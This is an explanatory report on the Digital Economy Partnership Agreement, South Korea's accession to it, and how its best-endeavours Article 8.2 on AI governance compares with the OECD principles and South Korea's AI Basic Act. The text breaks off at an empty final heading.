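# South Korea's Accession to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement and the Agreement's Article on Artificial Intelligence

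## What is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement?

The *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* (DEPA) is a treaty on digital trade that Singapore, New Zealand and Chile signed in June 2020. It contains binding rules and promises to cooperate on matters including electronic customs forms, online consumer protection, personal data, digital identity and artificial intelligence (AI). A Party is a state or separate customs territory for which the treaty is in force. South Korea became the fourth Party in May 2024 and Costa Rica the fifth in September 2026, according to the Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)* page.

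### What a digital trade agreement regulates

Digital trade has no single accepted definition. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement National Interest Analysis* (2020) uses a definition with growing support, which covers transactions in goods and services that digital technology makes possible, whether they are delivered digitally or physically. This includes both e-books and paper books ordered through an online marketplace and delivered by post.

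A digital trade agreement covers the laws and administrative procedures that affect sales to foreign customers. These rules determine whether customs accepts electronic forms, whether electronic contracts are legally valid, whether sellers may keep customer records on servers abroad, and what buyers can do if their goods never arrive.

Governments, led by the United States, had been putting rules on these questions into ordinary trade agreements since the early 2000s. *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade*, an article on the treaties that Singapore has promoted, counts 167 preferential trade agreements with digital provisions by the end of 2022, including 109 with a whole chapter on the subject. One of the fullest chapters was in the Trans-Pacific Partnership of 2016. After the United States withdrew, the remaining countries, including the three DEPA founders, carried the pact on as the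 Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP).

The DEPA covers digital trade in its own treaty rather than as part of a general trade agreement. Singapore and New Zealand both describe it as the world's first standalone digital trade agreement, which is a slight overstatement because the United States and Japan had signed a separate digital trade agreement in October 2019. New Zealand's officials were more careful in July 2020, when they told a parliamentary committee that it was "one of the first".

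### Why three small economies wrote it

The officials set out their reasons in that committee paper, the ministry's *Briefing for the Economic Development, Science and Innovation Committee* (2020). The World Trade Organization (WTO) was slow to produce new rules on digital trade, and its system for settling disputes was under threat. New Zealand's exporters are mostly small firms far from their markets, so differences between national rules cost them more than they would a large company. Moving early would also give New Zealand some influence over the rules that larger powers might later adopt. The officials called this strategy "concerted open plurilateralism". A few governments write an agreement, leave it open to any WTO member that can meet its standard, and design it so that the WTO can absorb it over time. These were New Zealand's reasons, but the other founders were in a similar position.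 Honey (2021), in *The DEPA at work*, describes all three as small, open economies.

The treaty has no tariff schedules, the product-by-product lists of import duties that fill much of an ordinary free trade agreement. The founders wanted to cut the costs of paperwork, incompatible computer systems and differing regulations. Existing tariff commitments remained in the Parties' other treaties, with which the DEPA coexists under Article 1.2. Leaving out tariffs probably also sped up the negotiations, which the three governments launched in May 2019. They had settled the substance by January 2020.

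New Zealand did not expect much direct economic gain from the DEPA. The commitments matched what it already did, so it did not have to change any laws to join, and the ministry judged the advantages and disadvantages to be of "modest economic significance". Larger effects would depend on other countries adopting the rules, which is why the agreement is divided into modules. The Asian Trade Centre's *Unpacking the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)* describes these modules as building blocks. A government can join the treaty, or it can stay outside and copy all or part of a module into another agreement or its own policy. The ministry's *Overview of the DEPA* notes that New Zealand has since built on the DEPA in its free trade agreements with the United Kingdom and the European Union.

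The founders signed the agreement electronically when it was 11 June 2020 by Greenwich time and already 12 June in New Zealand, which is why sources give both dates. According to the ministry's *DEPA text and resources* page, the agreement entered into force on 7 January 2021 for New Zealand and Singapore, and on 23 November 2021 for Chile.

### Binding rules and best-endeavours clauses

The DEPA has sixteen modules. Modules 2 to 11 contain the main commitments, and the others cover scope, administration, transparency, disputes, exceptions and final provisions. Commitments within the same module can differ considerably in strength, usually depending on the verb used.

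Article 3.2 is a binding rule that "No Party shall impose customs duties on electronic transmissions". If a customer in Chile downloads a program from a company in Singapore, Chile may not charge import duty on the download. It may still charge an internal tax, as long as the tax is consistent with the rest of the agreement. Compliance is easy to check because it depends only on whether a party charges such a duty.

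Article 2.3, on electronic transactions, contains both kinds of promise. Each Party "shall maintain" a legal framework consistent with the principles of either a 1996 United Nations model law on electronic commerce or a 2005 United Nations convention. Each Party also "shall endeavour to adopt" a 2017 model law on electronic transferable records, which are digital counterparts of documents such as bills of lading. The second promise is a best-endeavours clause, which requires a Party to try to do something but not to succeed. A government that drafts a bill on transferable records and loses the vote in parliament has arguably complied, while one that never looked at the model law would be in breach, though another Party might find that hard to prove. Article 8.2, on AI, also uses the verb "endeavour".

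Some clauses are weaker still. In Article 6.4, the Parties only "recognise the benefits" of consumers being able to use the internet services of their choice, which does not require them to act.

Honey observes that many of the DEPA's provisions are "soft law", and asks whether flexibility might be an advantage in a field that changes so fast. The description fits the modules on digital identity and emerging technology well, since governments mostly promised only to try on newer subjects. It fits less well where they already had settled practice and were willing to bind themselves. Parties must have a legal framework that protects personal information and measures against unsolicited commercial messages, and they must outlaw deceptive conduct towards online consumers. Their customs offices must normally release express parcels within six hours of receiving the documents, provided the parcels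 have arrived.

### Scope and exclusions

Under Article 1.1 the treaty applies to measures "that affect trade in the digital economy". "Measure" has a wide meaning here and includes any law, regulation, procedure, requirement or practice. Four areas fall outside:

- services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority, a phrase from the WTO's services agreement, where it means services supplied neither commercially nor in competition with other suppliers;
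- financial services, apart from the article on electronic payments;
- government procurement, apart from an article on cooperation in that field;
- information that a government holds or processes, or that someone else holds or processes for it, apart from the article on open government data.

Module 15 adds exceptions for measures that the agreement would otherwise cover. It incorporates the general exceptions of the WTO's agreements on goods and services, which cover aims such as protecting health. It also lets each Party apply measures that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, and it excludes taxes from the treaty almost entirely.

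### The Joint Committee

The DEPA is governed by a Joint Committee of government representatives from each Party. The agreement's text does not provide for a secretariat, and the Parties take turns chairing the committee and providing administrative support. The committee considers how the agreement is working, sets up subsidiary bodies, discusses proposed amendments, writes the procedural rules for arbitration and approves the terms on which new members may join. At each meeting, every Party must report on its plans and progress in carrying out the agreement.

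The committee makes decisions by consensus, which under Article 12.3 means that no Party present at the meeting objects. Any single government can therefore block a decision, but only if it attends. The committee cannot amend the treaty by itself. An amendment takes effect only after all the Parties have agreed to it in writing and completed their domestic approval procedures.

### Four articles without legal force

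Four articles of the 2020 text covered the subjects that usually cause the most argument in digital trade talks: equal treatment of digital products, encryption, the movement of data across borders, and the location of servers. Each opened with a statement that the Parties "affirm their level of commitments" on the subject, then set out a firm-sounding rule in quotation marks.

In Annex I, the Parties recorded their understanding that these four articles "do not create any rights or obligations" under the DEPA. Annex 14-A also excluded them from dispute settlement. This had the odd result that a Party could in principle take a complaint about a best-endeavours clause to arbitration, but not one about a blocked data transfer.

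The likely explanation is that the founders were already bound by other treaties, so a second enforceable copy of the commitments would have added little. New Zealand's officials described the articles on data as affirming existing commitments, and said that other agreements, including the CPTPP, already covered the DEPA's obligations. An enforceable copy mattered more for newcomers, because a country that had made no such promises in another treaty could have joined the DEPA, affirmed its existing level of commitments and been bound to nothing on these four subjects.

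### What the DEPA Protocol changed

The founders closed this gap with an amending treaty, the DEPA Protocol. The Joint Committee made its decision on the Protocol on 24 May 2023, and the three governments signed it on 15 July 2023. It entered into force in March 2024, about six weeks before South Korea became a Party. The ministry officially states that the Protocol "reinforces the legal certainty and enforceability of key rules". This understates the change, because the four articles previously had no legal force under the DEPA.

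Costa Rica's government attached an official Spanish translation of the whole Protocol to its approval bill, *Aprobación de la Adhesión de la República de Costa Rica al Acuerdo* (2025). The Protocol's nine short articles remove the "affirm" wording and the quotation marks, so that each rule now applies directly. They also end the effect of Annex I and Annex 14-A. A footnote confirms that dispute settlement now covers all four articles.

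| Article | Rule, binding since March 2024 | Other changes in the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3, digital products | A Party may not treat digital products from another Party less favourably than similar products. Subsidies and broadcasting are outside the rule. | Parties may keep preferences under treaties that they had signed before the Protocol took effect for them. A definition of broadcasting is new. |
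| 3.4, cryptography | A Party may not make the sale of a commercial product depend on the supplier handing over encryption keys or algorithm details, taking a local partner or using a particular cipher. | None of substance. |
| 4.3, data transfers | A Party must allow businesses to send information abroad, personal information included, unless a restriction serves a legitimate public policy objective and goes no further than the objective requires. | The rule protects the business of any "person of a Party". The 2020 text had "covered person", a CPTPP term that the DEPA did not define. |
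| 4.4, computing facilities | A Party may not require a business to use or place servers in its territory as a condition of operating there, with the same public policy exception. | The same change of term. |

The Protocol also exempts from the four articles any measure that a Party considers necessary to protect or promote indigenous rights, interests, duties and responsibilities in digital trade, so long as the measure is not used for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection. The clause came from New Zealand, where the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims that the Crown has broken the Treaty of Waitangi, had examined the CPTPP's rules on electronic commerce. RNZ's *Waitangi Tribunal finds Crown failed to meet Treaty obligations* reports that the tribunal found significant risks to Māori interests and held that relying on the CPTPP's exceptions fell short of the Crown's duty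 of active protection. The ministry's *Māori interests* page presents the new clause as a response to the tribunal's report. The DEPA already had an exception that allowed New Zealand to favour Māori, but any Party can use the new one and judge for itself what is necessary.

Neither the 2020 text nor the Protocol contains a source-code clause, which would stop governments from demanding a company's software source code as a condition of market access. The closest provision is Article 3.4, which covers only technical details about the cryptography in goods that use it. Mediation and arbitration now apply to more articles, but their procedures have not changed. Article 8.2 on AI keeps its 2020 wording and remains a best-endeavours clause.

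## How did South Korea join?

South Korea became a Party by accession, which means joining an existing treaty on terms that its current Parties approve. It applied in September 2021 and became a Party on 3 May 2024. It was the first country to accede to the DEPA, and the founders had not finished writing the accession procedure when the South Korean government decided to apply.

### The accession procedure

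Article 16.4 of the treaty covers accession, and the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) Accession Process* sets out the steps in detail.

1. An interested government talks informally to all the Parties.
2. It sends a formal request to New Zealand, the treaty's depositary, which keeps the official documents and receives notices from governments. New Zealand passes the request on to the other Parties.
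3. The Joint Committee decides by consensus whether to open the process, and makes its decision public. If the committee cannot agree, the applicant may go on consulting the Parties and the committee may return to the question later.
4. If the committee agrees, it sets up an Accession Working Group with representatives of every Party. The applicant shows the group what it has done to meet the treaty's standards and identifies any laws and regulations that it still has to change. The group then recommends terms of accession in a written report, which its members must approve by consensus.
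5. The Joint Committee decides, again by consensus, whether to approve the terms and invite the applicant to join. The applicant then has six months to deposit an instrument of accession, the formal document by which it accepts the terms. The Parties can agree to extend this period.
6. The applicant completes its own legal procedures and deposits the instrument with New Zealand. Each existing Party completes its procedures for accepting the newcomer and notifies New Zealand.

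An applicant becomes a member 60 days after it deposits its instrument of accession or on the day the last existing Party has notified New Zealand, whichever is later. One existing Party could therefore delay an applicant's membership, so the Joint Committee may make a different arrangement if a Party is significantly late.

An applicant has to meet two benchmarks. It must demonstrate how it will comply with all the DEPA's existing provisions, and it must undertake to start "meaningful collaborations and projects" with some or all of the Parties. The projects should have commercially meaningful results, either by helping businesses connect with each other digitally or by addressing new digital issues. The applicant and the Parties choose the projects case by case.

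The first benchmark leaves little to negotiate. In ordinary free trade negotiations, governments exchange tariff cuts and argue over the text, but a DEPA applicant accepts the existing text, and the working group checks the applicant's laws against it. This check is presumably stricter for binding rules than for best-endeavours clauses. The second benchmark is looser because the applicant only promises to begin projects, with no minimum number or deadline.

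### The decision to apply

South Korean law required the government to consult the public before planning to join. The trade ministry held a hearing at the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry on 11 May 2021 under the Act on the Conclusion and Implementation of Trade Treaties (Joo, *Ministry of Industry Holds Public Hearing*, Asia Business Daily). Six days later, ministers responsible for external economic policy confirmed that South Korea would seek accession. They hoped to start negotiations by the end of the year, but the date depended on when the founders settled the accession procedure (Joo, *Government Formalizes Membership in 'DEPA'*).

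The same act requires the government to report its accession plan to the National Assembly. According to a Financial News (2026) article on South Korea's possible accession to the CPTPP, the government reports the plan to the Assembly's standing committees, including those for trade and foreign affairs, after the ministers adopt a resolution.

By September the government had completed its economic feasibility assessment, held the hearing and reported to the Assembly. It had also secured the support of the DEPA members in informal consultations, according to Kwon in *Government Initiates Accession Process for Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*. Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of digital regulation, records that South Korea notified the members of its intention on 6 September. On that day the trade minister, Yeo Han-gu, told Singapore's trade minister in a video conference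 that the request would follow later in the month, as Joo reported in *Yeo Han-gu "Will Notify Intention to Join Digital Economy Partnership Agreement"*. This was part of the informal first stage. On 12 September the trade ministry announced that it would send its formal notice to New Zealand the next day, and that notice officially began the process.

### The government's reasons

Hong Nam-ki, the deputy prime minister who chaired the ministers' meeting in May 2021, argued for joining early. Hong said that digital rules agreed between two or a few countries might become global standards, and that digital markets tend to lock in the dominance of leading companies. Hong also expected freer movement of data, easier electronic commerce and more compatible national systems to speed up South Korea's digital transition.

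Trade officials put more weight on foreign markets. Yang Ki-wook, the ministry's director of free trade agreement policy, expected the DEPA to grow mainly in the Asia-Pacific, where an early member could help build a network. Yang also linked joining the DEPA with the Digital New Deal, the government's domestic digital programme. In June 2023, Ahn Duk-geun, then trade minister, described Singapore, New Zealand and Chile as hubs from which South Korean companies could sell digital content and services to South-East Asia, Oceania and Latin America. The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Joins Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* reported these remarks.

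The export argument is difficult to assess because press reports on the feasibility assessment give none of its figures. New Zealand's officials had expected little direct gain from the same treaty. South Korea also had a digital agreement with Singapore from January 2023, so the new commitments mattered mainly for trade with New Zealand, Chile and any countries that joined later. The argument about influence is more convincing because it depends less on the size of the founders' markets than on whether other countries adopt the rules. New Zealand had reasoned in much the same way.

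AI was a minor part of the case for joining. When the government described the treaty in May 2021, it listed AI governance among several subjects for international cooperation, along with digital identity, financial technology, data innovation and open public information.

It is unclear whether anyone in South Korea objected. Joo's report announced the hearing before it took place, and Kwon's September report mentioned only that it had happened. Neither includes an objection or a government reply to one, but this is weak evidence of agreement because both reports rely on ministry announcements.

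### The talks

The Joint Committee opened the process quickly. In October 2021, ministers launched South Korea's Accession Working Group, chaired by Singapore, on the sidelines of Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) meetings. Chile had signed the agreement but was not yet a Party, but a footnote to the accession procedure allowed all signatories to take part in accession meetings during 2021.

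South Korea and the founders held six rounds of talks. Maeil Business Newspaper's *South Korea joins DEPA as first non-founding partner* said the talks were meant to complete the legal and institutional checks required for accession. The Asia Business Daily also reported that South Korea had reviewed the necessary domestic laws and systems. Neither the newspapers nor the governments' joint releases identified a specific law or an amendment. South Korea may therefore have joined without changing its laws, as New Zealand did, but the public accounts do not confirm this.

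Costa Rica's later application gives a better idea of what such a review covers. In *Aprobación de la Adhesión de la República de Costa Rica al Acuerdo*, the government said it had presented its rules and practices in every area of the treaty, including electronic invoicing, consumer protection and personal data. It had consulted twelve public bodies, including the central bank, the ministry overseeing the tax authorities, the data protection agency and the electoral tribunal. South Korea's review probably covered similar areas, because the benchmark was the same. Conflicts with existing law would also have mattered in South Korea, where treaties have the same effect as domestic law, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

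The talks reached what ministers called their "substantial conclusion" in Paris on 8 June 2023. The working group agreed that South Korea had demonstrated how it would comply with the agreement, which met the first benchmark. For the second, the governments named four areas with potential for joint projects: electronic invoicing, consumer protection, electronic trade documents and cross-border data transfers. AI was not among them. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint press release on the Accession of the Republic of Korea*, which announced the four areas, did not describe any specific project, so the second benchmark seems to have required little more than a shared intention at that stage.

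### Why some reports give 2023 as the date

Several newspapers reported in June 2023 that South Korea had already joined. The Korea Times' *Korea joins int'l digital economy agreement* (2023) began by stating that South Korea "has acceded" to the DEPA but ended by explaining that domestic and other procedures remained. Maeil Business Newspaper and the Asia Business Daily ran similar headlines and also mentioned the remaining steps.

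The governments' own wording made the mistake easy to make. The title of their release included "Accession of the Republic of Korea". In *Opening Remarks by Minister S Iswaran at meeting to announce substantial conclusion*, Singapore's minister Iswaran (2023) welcomed South Korea "as our fourth Party" while also urging the governments to finalise the accession in good time. "Substantial conclusion" is a diplomatic expression meaning that the negotiators had settled the substance. The term does not appear in the accession procedure, but it corresponds roughly to the fourth of the six steps. South Korea still had to deposit its instrument, and the founders had to complete their own approvals.

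Digital Policy Alert labels the June 2023 announcement "adopted" and the 3 May 2024 event "in force". South Korea had the rights and duties of a Party only from 3 May 2024.

### From conclusion to membership

The South Korean government wanted the agreement to take effect for the country before the end of 2023 but missed that target by four months. When the ministers met again in Paris in May 2024 to welcome South Korea, they did not explain the delay. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint Press Release on the successful accession of the Republic of Korea* refers only to the "completion of the legal procedures" and gives no date for the Joint Committee's approval of the terms or for the deposit of South Korea's instrument.

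Under the 60-day rule, South Korea must have deposited its instrument by 4 March 2024 for its membership to begin on 3 May 2024. It could have done so earlier if one of the founders was late in notifying New Zealand.

The DEPA Protocol may explain the delay. South Korea acceded to the agreement and the Protocol on the same day, as the Joint Committee recorded in its later decision on Costa Rica. The Protocol took effect on 20 March 2024, 60 days after the last founder reported completing its domestic procedures. New Zealand must have received that report around 20 January, too late for South Korea to join both treaties in 2023. However, the founders could have admitted South Korea to the original agreement first, so the Protocol may not be the whole reason. South Korea's own procedures may also have taken longer than planned.

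It is unclear whether those procedures included a vote in the National Assembly. The government had to report its accession plan to Assembly committees before negotiations began, and it had done so by September 2021. That report is different from consent to the finished treaty, and neither the joint releases nor the press coverage of the accession mentions a vote on consent. Costa Rica's process is much better documented because its government put the treaty, the Protocol and the terms of accession before the legislature in a single bill.

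### The members and applicants that followed

Iswaran had predicted that South Korea's accession would set the precedent for later ones, and Costa Rica's followed the same sequence. In January 2025, ministers announced the end of its talks (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Joint press release on the substantial conclusion of discussions*). Four months later, the Joint Committee approved terms for Costa Rica to join both the agreement and the Protocol. Costa Rica received no extra time to phase in obligations, but it had twelve months to deposit its instrument of accession instead of the standard six.

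As Ruiz Hidalgo noted, Costa Rica's legislature approved the accession on 12 May 2026, four days before the deadline. Membership then depended on the other Parties confirming that they had finished their own procedures, according to Marcasur's *Costa Rica Advances Toward Membership in Global Digital Trade Bloc*.

| Step | South Korea | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|
| Formal request | September 2021 | 23 December 2022 |
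| Substantial conclusion of talks | 8 June 2023 | January 2025 |
| Joint Committee approves terms | No date in the joint releases | 16 May 2025 |
| Instrument deposited | By 4 March 2024, inferred from the 60-day rule | Deadline of 16 May 2026 |
| Membership | 3 May 2024 | September 2026 |

South Korea became a member about eleven months after its talks ended, while Costa Rica took about twenty months. The original plan to finish by the end of 2023 would have allowed less than seven months, so it was probably too optimistic.

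South Korea has also worked to bring in other members. Ahn had promised in June 2023 to support other applicants, and the next trade minister, Cheong Inkyo, said in May 2024 that the country would act as a bridge between founding and new members. It later chaired the Accession Working Group for Peru, whose talks reached substantive conclusion in January 2026. The Korea Times' *Peru set to take part in DEPA* reported that the South Korean ministry expected new export opportunities in electronic commerce, data services and digital content. It also said Peru would "soon" become a member, but Peru was still an applicant eight months later.

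The Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry listed eight applicants in September 2026: China, Canada, Peru, the United Arab Emirates, El Salvador, Ukraine, Uruguay and Thailand. China and Canada have been at the working-group stage the longest, and both had already reached it when South Korea concluded its talks in June 2023. As a member of the Joint Committee, South Korea can now block any of these applications.

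## What does the AI clause say, and what does it require of South Korea?

Article 8.2 requires South Korea to try to promote ethical and governance frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI, which the treaty calls "AI Governance Frameworks". When South Korea adopts such a framework, it must also try to consider internationally recognised principles. The article does not require it to pass a law on AI or achieve a particular result.

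### The four paragraphs

Paragraphs 1 and 2 of the article create no duties. In paragraph 1 the Parties recognise that AI is spreading through the digital economy. In paragraph 2 they recognise that governance frameworks are important and acknowledge the benefits of "ultimately ensuring" that these frameworks align internationally. The stated purpose of alignment is to make AI easier to adopt and use across the Parties' territories. A company that designs a product for one country's rules could then sell it in another without redesigning it.

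In *デジタル経済連携協定（DEPA）の意義に関する一考察*, a discussion paper for Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), Watanabe (渡辺, 2024) argues that compatible AI rules would lower the cost of entering foreign markets and help guarantee a standard of protection. The paper also connects the clause with Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. Singapore already had this guide and wanted companies that followed it to be able to expand abroad easily.

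The duties are in paragraphs 3 and 4. Under paragraph 3, the Parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption" of AI Governance Frameworks. The paragraph does not specify who should adopt them, so a government could probably comply by encouraging companies to follow a voluntary code. Paragraph 4 applies only when the Parties adopt a framework. They must then try to consider internationally recognised principles or guidelines, including explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values. Explainability means being able to tell people, in terms they can understand, why an AI system produced a result.

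The *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* imposes a firmer version of this duty for personal data. Under Article 4.2, each Party must have a legal framework that protects personal information, and "shall take into account" the principles of relevant international bodies when developing it. A country without such a framework would breach Article 4.2, but a country without an AI framework could still comply with Article 8.2 by trying to promote one. Watanabe sees a resemblance between the two articles because both list what national rules should contain, and considers Article 8.2 more concrete than the rest of its module.

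### Comparison with the OECD AI Principles

The four principles in paragraph 4 closely match part of the OECD AI Principles, which OECD governments adopted in May 2019, the month DEPA negotiations began. The OECD document is a non-binding recommendation. It sets out five principles for organisations and individuals that develop or operate AI, and five recommendations for governments on matters such as research, skills and international cooperation.

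| OECD principle (2019 wording) | Counterpart in Article 8.2 |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Paragraph 2 mentions the economic and social importance of AI frameworks. |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Paragraph 4 names both. |
| Transparency and explainability | Paragraph 4 names both. |
| Robustness, security and safety | Paragraph 3 refers to "safe" use. |
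| Accountability | Paragraph 3 refers to "responsible" use. |

Paragraph 4 therefore names two of the five OECD principles. Its list is open-ended, so a Party could also consider robustness and accountability. Leaving them out still matters, because the OECD's robustness principle deals most directly with dangerous failures. It calls for systems that work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and for risk management throughout a system's life.

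South Korea, Chile and New Zealand are all OECD members and endorsed the principles in 2019. Paragraph 4 therefore added little to what South Korea had already accepted, except that the promise to try was now part of a treaty.

Article 8.2 names no standard and does not define AI, although the OECD document does. The article does not require governments to test AI systems, set up a regulator or make companies report incidents. It refers only to the use of AI, so a framework could comply without covering how companies train their models.

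The article also lacks its own duty to cooperate, which is surprising because the other three articles in Module 8 are mainly about cooperation. On government procurement, for example, the Parties "shall undertake cooperation activities". The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade described AI as an area where the Parties would work together to promote frameworks. The only binding basis for that work is Article 12.5, a general duty to cooperate in implementing the agreement.

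### Could another Party enforce it?

The DEPA's dispute settlement system covered Article 8.2 from the start, and the DEPA Protocol did not change that. To see how much practical effect this has, suppose South Korea had adopted an AI framework that left out explainability, and Chile complained.

Chile would first have to show that the framework affected trade in the digital economy. This would be easy if the rules applied to recruitment software that Chilean companies sold in South Korea. Complaints about banks using AI to assess loans or police using facial recognition would probably fail at this stage, because the treaty excludes financial services and services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority.

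The two governments would then hold consultations. If these failed, Chile could request a tribunal of three arbitrators 60 days after South Korea received the request for consultations. The tribunal would have 150 days to produce an initial report and normally another 30 days for the final one, so the process would take about nine months if the governments appointed arbitrators promptly. Chile could ask for consultations on a draft law, but it could not go to arbitration until South Korea had adopted it. Chile could also propose mediation, which South Korea could decline.

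The wording of Article 8.2 would be Chile's main problem. A Party can consider a principle without adopting it, and the word "endeavour" weakens even the duty to consider. South Korea could probably defend itself with the minutes of an advisory committee that had discussed explainability and rejected it as too expensive for small companies. The tribunal is not allowed to add to the Parties' obligations, so it could not supply a standard of explainability that the article lacks. Chile would have a reasonable case only if South Korea had no record of considering the subject.

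South Korea would probably not need to rely on an exception. The general exceptions cover aims such as protecting health and public order, and ignoring explainability hardly seems necessary for either. The security exception is easier to use. Watanabe notes that it is much wider than the WTO's version, which lists the circumstances in which a government may invoke it. South Korea could plausibly invoke the agreement's security exception for AI with military uses, but not for recruitment software.

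If Chile won, South Korea would have to correct the breach "whenever possible". It would have a reasonable period to do so (as a guideline, no more than 15 months from the final report). It could comply by reviewing explainability properly and then reaching the same conclusion as before.

If South Korea refused to do even that, Chile could negotiate for compensation and, if the two could not agree, suspend benefits of equivalent effect. In an ordinary free trade agreement, this often means raising tariffs. The DEPA has no tariff concessions to suspend, and the remedy covers only concessions under the DEPA, so Chile could not suspend those in its separate free trade agreement with South Korea.

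Chile would also have to look first for benefits to suspend in the same subject matter, but suspending its own promise to promote AI frameworks would put no pressure on South Korea. If the circumstances were serious enough, Chile could suspend benefits in another subject, for example by restricting data transfers by South Korean companies, but this would also inconvenience their Chilean customers. Chile would struggle to justify any significant retaliation, since its software exporters would probably find it cheaper to sell in a market without explainability rules. The main consequence for South Korea would be embarrassment, because the governments must publish the tribunal's final report.

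For the same reason, a trade dispute over AI would more likely concern rules that exporters found too strict. The complaining government would rely on the DEPA's binding articles, such as those on data transfers or equal treatment of digital products, rather than on Article 8.2.

Only Parties can use the dispute system, so companies and individuals cannot bring a case themselves. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade confirmed that the agreement has no mechanism for disputes between investors and states. Treaties have the force of domestic law in South Korea, but a court there would probably find Article 8.2 too vague to use in deciding a case.

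### Firmer duties that apply to AI rules

Other parts of the treaty place clearer duties on South Korea when it regulates AI. Under Article 13.2, it must promptly publish its laws, regulations, procedures and general administrative rulings on any matter that the DEPA covers. Because the DEPA covers AI, this includes the decrees and procedures that put an AI law into practice. South Korea must also publish proposed measures in advance when possible and, where appropriate, give other Parties and interested persons a reasonable opportunity to comment.

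Other Parties can ask South Korea questions under Article 13.5. If Chile asked how a draft decree dealt with explainability, South Korea would have to provide information and respond, whether or not it had already notified Chile of the draft. Chile could also make a written request under the mediation rules, which require a written response within 20 days. Such requests are probably the most useful tool for a government worried about another Party's AI rules, because it can make them without proving a breach.

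Foreign companies also receive some procedural protection. If a South Korean regulator opened a case against a Singaporean AI developer, it would have to give the company reasonable notice wherever possible. It would also have to let the company present its arguments before a final decision, when time and the public interest allowed. South Korea must provide for impartial review of such decisions where warranted.

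Article 16.6 limits these duties by letting a Party withhold information if disclosing it would break the Party's own law, impede law enforcement, harm the public interest or damage a company's legitimate commercial interests. South Korea could use this article to keep a developer's confidential safety tests from other governments.

Each Party must report its progress to the Joint Committee, including on Article 8.2, so a Party that had done nothing about AI might have to explain why to the others. However, Article 12.5 does not specify what the reports should contain or require governments to publish them, so the public may never learn what a Party said about AI.

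### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act goes much further than Article 8.2. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, seven months after South Korea joined the DEPA, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. Their main duties are as follows:

- Companies must tell users in advance when a product or service relies on generative AI or "high-impact" AI, a category that includes certain uses in health care, recruitment and lending. They must also label AI-generated content.
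- Providers of high-impact AI must manage risks, arrange human supervision and keep records of their safety measures. As far as technically possible, they must be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them.
- Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and must have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.
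- Foreign companies above certain size thresholds must appoint a representative in South Korea if they have no office there.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000. The government announced a grace period of at least a year, so companies could expect no fines before January 2027.

The Act covers most of the principles in Article 8.2. The rules on notice and labelling promote transparency, the duty to explain results covers explainability, and human supervision fits human-centred values. The Act is less specific about fairness. Companies need only endeavour to assess how high-impact AI affects people's fundamental rights. Article 8.2 has no equivalent to the Act's safety duties for the largest models.

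The DEPA cannot have required a law like this, because the Accession Working Group accepted in June 2023 that South Korea met the treaty's standards, eighteen months before the Assembly passed the Act. South Korea had published national ethics standards for AI in December 2020, and these alone would probably have satisfied Article 8.2.

There is also little sign that the DEPA influenced the Act. Members of the Assembly began introducing AI bills in 2020, before South Korea applied to join the DEPA. The Act's purpose clause refers to people's rights and dignity, their quality of life and national competitiveness, but not to trade commitments. It is unclear whether any official paper on the bill cited the DEPA as a reason for it.

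### Does a soft clause help?

There is little public evidence of joint work on AI under the DEPA. When South Korea's talks concluded, the governments named possible projects but did not include AI among them. Watanabe found no information about regulatory dialogues under the agreement as of January 2024, although this was before South Korea became a Party. Officials may have discussed AI in the Joint Committee without announcing it.

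The case for soft law depends on such discussions taking place. Honey (2021), in *Enabling trust, trade flows, and innovation*, argues that the DEPA offers a platform for collaboration in less familiar areas such as AI. Rules can then develop as governments learn more about the technology, and countries can adapt them to local conditions. Traditional trade negotiations can take years or decades, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes quickly.

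The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade similarly said in 2020 that there was more to learn before the Parties could develop trade rules on emerging technologies. *Norm entrepreneurship in digital trade* also attributes the soft wording of Singapore-led agreements to the early stage of rulemaking. One benefit of the flexible approach is that Article 8.2 applies to today's general-purpose chatbots and agents without amendment, whereas a definition of AI written in 2020 might have fitted them badly.

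It is less clear that the clause has helped governments develop better rules. Honey acknowledged that much work remained to "put flesh on the bones" in areas such as AI. The New Zealand ministry thought Module 8 might be the part of the treaty most open to expansion. Yet the founders did not change the AI clause when they amended the DEPA in 2023. They may have thought it was still too early for trade rules on AI, but they did not add a duty to cooperate either.

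Watanabe doubts that AI cooperation needs a trade treaty. The principles in Article 8.2 already appeared in several other sets of AI principles, and governments were working on compatible AI rules elsewhere. In 2023, for example, the G7 agreed on an action plan supporting international technical standards and discussions about risk assessment, audits and possible certification schemes. Another forum could duplicate this work, fragment the discussion and give national officials more to coordinate. Watanabe suspects that trade specialists praised the DEPA partly because they knew too little about what digital policy officials were already doing.

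This objection is only partly convincing for South Korea, because Watanabe was considering whether Japan should join. Japan is in the G7, but none of the DEPA's Parties are, so the treaty gives them a forum for discussion that the G7 does not. The DEPA overlaps much more with the OECD, since every Party except Singapore is a member.

Watanabe also sees a possible future role for trade law. Trade lawyers have long experience of distinguishing genuine regulation from disguised protectionism, mainly by examining whether a measure is reasonable and necessary for its stated aim. Governments could use that experience if they later agreed more detailed rules on AI, but Article 8.2 contains almost nothing a tribunal could apply it to.

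## How do trade agreements bear on the governance of AI?

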